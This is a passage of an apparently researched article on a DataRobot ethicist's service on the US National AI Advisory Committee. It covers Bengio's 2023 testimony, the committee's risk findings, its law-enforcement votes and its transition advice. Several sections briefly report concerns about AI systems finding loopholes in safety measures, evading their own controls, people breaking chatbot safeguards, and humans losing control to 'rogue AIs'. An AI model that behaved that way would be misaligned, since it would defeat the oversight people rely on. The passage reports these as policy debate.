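It is unclear which of these ideas, if any, came from Mahmoudian. The committee's members may not have written all of the text. In July 2022, NIST announced a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, published the contract's tasks, which included drafting the committee's reports using the institute's own research and input from members. CAIDP objected to the contract and complained that the committee was slow to publish its records.

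The report also includes statements from individual members. In one, four members from the AFL-CIO, Data & Society, Brooklyn Law School and the AI company Vera wanted the committee to base its work on civil and human rights and to pay more attention to policing and low-wage work. Mahmoudian did not sign it, which is weak evidence that she disagreed. Her biography in the report describes her as leading a team of applied AI ethicists at DataRobot, so she may still have had a team in May 2023.

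### AI Futures and the August 2023 hearing

In June 2023 the committee planned to replace its five groups with nine new ones, including AI Futures, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. A later member list, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists Mahmoudian and Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University as co-chairs of AI Futures. The other members were Jack Clark of Anthropic, the philosopher David Danks, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon.

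The group held a public hearing on August 3, 2023, which the official notice, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), called a briefing session. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) gives its title as "Harnessing AI for the Benefit of Humanity". The speakers were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The earliest clear record of Mahmoudian as co-chair dates from February 2024, so she may or may not have held the position then.

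In his *NAIAC written statement*, Bengio (2023) accepted that AI could bring enormous economic gains, but only if governments dealt with its risks. He described bias and discrimination as already well established. Misuse could threaten democracy and national security within one to three years (by August 2026). Humans could lose control of AI in as little as five years, putting humanity's existence at risk, although he stressed that this timing was very uncertain.

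He asked for national regulation that could adapt quickly, and for an international agreement. He argued that the first step should be talks between the United States and China on principles for managing AI risks, including a promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other. Once the two agreed, it would be easier to bring in other countries. He wanted poorer countries to join too, because computer and biological viruses cross borders easily, and he thought a share of AI's benefits would give them a reason to sign.

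He also asked for much more research. Some would be open work on AI safety and governance, and the rest would be secret work on defences against "rogue AIs", whether someone built them to do harm or their makers lost control of them. A network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do the secret work, mostly with government money. Spreading the laboratories across countries would draw on more talent and protect the work if democracy weakened in one of them.

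These proposals somewhat conflict. China could easily mistake a secret research network among US allies for a weapons programme, which would make the agreement Bengio wanted first harder to reach. A promise not to attack would help only if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

### The October 2023 findings on risk

In October 2023, the committee published *The Potential Future Risks of AI*, which drew on the hearing. The paper was meant to be the first in a series on AI's opportunities and risks.

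The findings begin with misuse and accidents. A language model learns to predict text, but people can use it to translate, write advertisements or produce misinformation in bulk. Other systems do harm while optimising for the goal their makers chose, as when software that maximises clicks also polarises its users. Safety measures can fail when people find ways round them or an AI system finds a loophole itself.

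The committee distinguished exposure to AI from unemployment. A job may involve many tasks that AI can do and still survive, because the market may grow or AI may help weaker workers improve. The committee worried that inequality could rise sharply even as productivity grew, unless the government tracked changes in the labour market and helped people retrain. It also mentioned wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. The social harms it listed were loss of privacy, copyright infringement, growing dependence on AI, and deepfakes.

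The catastrophic risks were AI that acts in ways its developers don't understand, interference in elections, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and manipulation through social media. The committee noted that experts disagree about whether AI will reach superhuman ability and whether these dangers should be called "catastrophic". It also observed that many of them are extreme versions of the misuse, accidents and social harms it had already described. Convincing fake videos, for example, can damage one person's reputation or an election. Some of the same precautions therefore apply.

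Some of the evidence was thin. The committee supported the claim that AI systems might evade their own controls with a news report about researchers who had broken through chatbots' safety measures, which is a different problem. It cited a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics as evidence of AI acting unpredictably.

The findings then list remedies that experts had suggested:

- Regulation: flexible rules that target uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with some of the AI companies' voluntary promises made compulsory. Some systems might need outside verification, registration or a licence.
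- Research: open work on safety and governance, and classified work on malicious users and loss of control.
- Safety measures: a ban on AI designed to harm people, "kill switches" for rogue systems, secure hardware, safety standards that high-risk products must meet before sale, and removal of products that break the rules.
- Companies: internal ethics frameworks that include human oversight.
- The public: clear notice when people are dealing with an AI, and education about what it can and can't do.
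- Other countries: cooperation that extends beyond traditional US allies.

Bengio's influence is easy to see in the flexible regulation and the division between open and classified research. But the committee left out his dates and did not mention China, which he had put first. The result is easier for a politically mixed committee to publish but less useful to an official who has to decide what to do first.

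The committee presented these remedies as the experts' suggestions, and NIST's *Archived Information* (2025) lists the findings as "non-decisional" documents, separate from formal recommendations. The committee therefore did not itself call for licences or kill switches, and the suggestions can't be attributed to Mahmoudian either. That month the committee formally recommended a more modest step, a rapid response team drawn from several agencies to monitor risks and work with industry and academia on safer AI.

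### The statement on existential risk

In October 2023, the committee also issued *On AI and Existential Risk*, a two-sentence statement. The committee said that arguments about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, should not distract from AI's existing risks or crowd out its potential benefits to society.

This does not contradict the findings, since the committee didn't deny that an existential risk might exist. The disagreement is about attention and money. An agency with ten AI specialists can't assign all ten to both biased hiring software and bioweapons, so the committee had some reason for concern. But it gave no example of existential risk displacing other work, and several of the remedies in its findings, such as safety standards and research into how models reach their decisions, would help with both kinds of risk. Congress had also told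 the committee to follow progress towards artificial general intelligence. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), submitted on October 18, quotes this duty.

The committee met the next day to hear the working groups' findings, according to NIST's official notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023). It probably considered both texts then. Neither text names its authors, and there appear to be no public minutes showing who drafted them or how Mahmoudian voted. Her testimony to Congress that July focused on bias, privacy and explaining AI's decisions, all existing problems. That fits the statement's priorities, but many committee members shared them.

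### The science panel and four votes in February 2024

The clearest record of Mahmoudian at work on the committee is NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024), for February 22, which identify her as co-chair of AI Futures. Her group had organised a panel on AI and science with five speakers:

- Jeff Dean of Google thought that universities, government and companies could solve major problems in medicine, climate and materials by working together.
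- Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology showed how AI speeds up scientific modelling and the design of medical devices.
- Ece Kamar of Microsoft wanted AI that could connect natural phenomena at different scales, but warned that adversaries could misuse powerful models.
- Rachel Mandelbaum, a physicist at Carnegie Mellon, argued that the United States would get more from its large scientific projects if AI helped researchers to analyse the data.
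- Kevin Murphy of NASA explained how AI could open scientific data to the public.

Mahmoudian thanked the speakers and invited questions from the members, who asked about the social sciences and changes to graduate courses. The minutes record no opinion of hers on the subject. The panel's subject was close to her old field, since astronomy produces the kind of large, complex datasets that Mandelbaum described.

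In May 2024 the committee published recommendations on AI for scientific progress and findings on science and medicine, which very likely resulted from this panel and a second one in April. The group had also planned to publish on AI and the economy within six months. NIST's list of the committee's work up to January 2025 contains proceedings on workers but nothing on economic growth, so that plan may have lapsed.

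At the same meeting, the committee voted on four items from its law-enforcement subcommittee. Three concerned transparency about how federal law-enforcement agencies use AI. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but could leave some out under exceptions for common commercial products and for sensitive police work. Mahmoudian voted to "approve w/ edits" on each item.

| Item | What it proposed | Result |
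|---|---|---|
| Year 1 Roadmap | A plan for the subcommittee's work, which classified police uses of AI and the legal and ethical issues they raise | 1 approved, 18 approved with edits, 5 absent |
| Common commercial products | Agencies should list commercial AI tools if police use them in ways that affect people's rights or safety | 7 approved, 11 approved with edits, 1 recused, 5 absent |
| Sensitive law enforcement | Agencies should leave out a tool only if disclosure would seriously harm investigations or endanger people, and should record and review each exception | 16 approved with edits, 1 recused, 7 absent |
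| Public use policies | Agencies should write rules for each high-risk AI tool, and publish them if the tool belongs in the inventory | 15 approved with edits, 8 absent |

The item on commercial products would matter for tools such as face recognition software. An agency could omit the software from the inventory because it was a common commercial product, even if officers used it to identify suspects. Under the proposal, the agency would have to base that decision on how officers used the software.

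These votes reveal little about Mahmoudian's own views. Nobody voted against any of the items, and on the last two everyone who voted chose the same option as she did. The minutes attribute several suggestions to other members. Danks, for example, pointed out that public rules for every high-risk tool would conflict with the exception for sensitive police work, and the subcommittee agreed to change the text. The minutes do not show which edits, if any, Mahmoudian herself wanted.

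### What the White House took up

In its May 2024 report, the committee matched its first-year recommendations with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Some matches are much closer than others:

| First-year recommendation | Biden's order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in federal agencies | Required one at each agency | Close |
| A council to coordinate policy on all emerging technology | Created a White House council on AI | Narrower |
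| A trial of NIST's guide to managing AI risks in at least three agencies | Called on a range of agencies to use the guide | Close |
| The National AI Research Resource | Launched a pilot | Partial |
| Easier immigration for technology workers | Ordered a review of the rules, with changes where needed | Partial |
| A digital service academy and more training for federal staff | Set hiring priorities and called for faster hiring | Partial |

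The committee also claimed matches on international cooperation, climate research and the rights-based approach that the four members had wanted.

The research resource fell under Mahmoudian's research group, and federal training fell under her workforce group. The observatory and the labour market data are not among the matches.

The committee said the actions on its list "correspond" to its advice, which is a fair word because a match doesn't prove that the advice caused the action. A separate federal task force had already produced the plan for the research resource in January 2023, so the White House might well have launched the pilot without the committee's advice. The chief AI officers are better evidence of the committee's influence, because the order gave them much the same duties as the committee had proposed: promoting AI in their agencies and managing its risks.

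### Advice to the Trump administration

The committee began discussing a report for the next administration before the 2024 election. An October agenda, NAIAC (2024), includes a draft "Transition Report" and still lists AI Futures as a working group. MeriTalk reported that the committee approved a draft on January 28, 2025, eight days after Donald Trump returned to office.

The draft, NAIAC (2025), covers ten areas: the workforce, public understanding of AI, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, benefits for the American people, and law enforcement. The committee tied its advice to Trump's first-term orders on AI and put competitiveness first. Much of the advice carried over from the Biden years, including more money for NIST and its AI Safety Institute, published methods for testing model security, a national campaign to teach people about AI, and help for workers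 who lose their jobs to it.

The committee also wanted a shared system for testing AI products, modelled on FedRAMP, the programme that sets common security standards for the cloud services that federal agencies buy. Mahmoudian had similarly told Congress in 2023 that standard procedures would speed up the military's evaluation of AI. She may not have written this part of the draft, however, and there seems to be no public roll call showing how she voted on it.

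In March, the committee voted on a final version of its transition recommendations, which was to go to the White House through NIST and the commerce secretary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). It is unclear whether the administration acted on any of the recommendations.

### The end of her term

According to the committee's member list, Mahmoudian's term ran from April 2022 to April 2025. That is the scheduled end date, so she may have left earlier or been reappointed by the secretary, though there is no public sign of either. The list, saved in January 2025, still describes her as DataRobot's ethicist, four months after she left the company according to The Org. This casts a little doubt on The Org's date, because the list shows new employers for at least two other members.

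Nearly all the other members' terms also ended in April 2025. Only four people on the list, who had joined in September 2024, had terms that ran to September 2027. The law requires at least nine members, so the committee would have needed new or reappointed members to continue as Congress intended. A July 2025 copy of NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page showed no upcoming meetings.

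The committee's status since then is uncertain. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had cut more than 100 science-focused advisory committees, but NAIAC may not have been one of them. It still existed in law that month, according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the AI initiative. Because Congress created the committee, abolishing it would normally take another law, though an administration can leave the seats empty. Congress may settle the question when it decides whether to renew the 2020 Act, a step under consideration in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January hearing.
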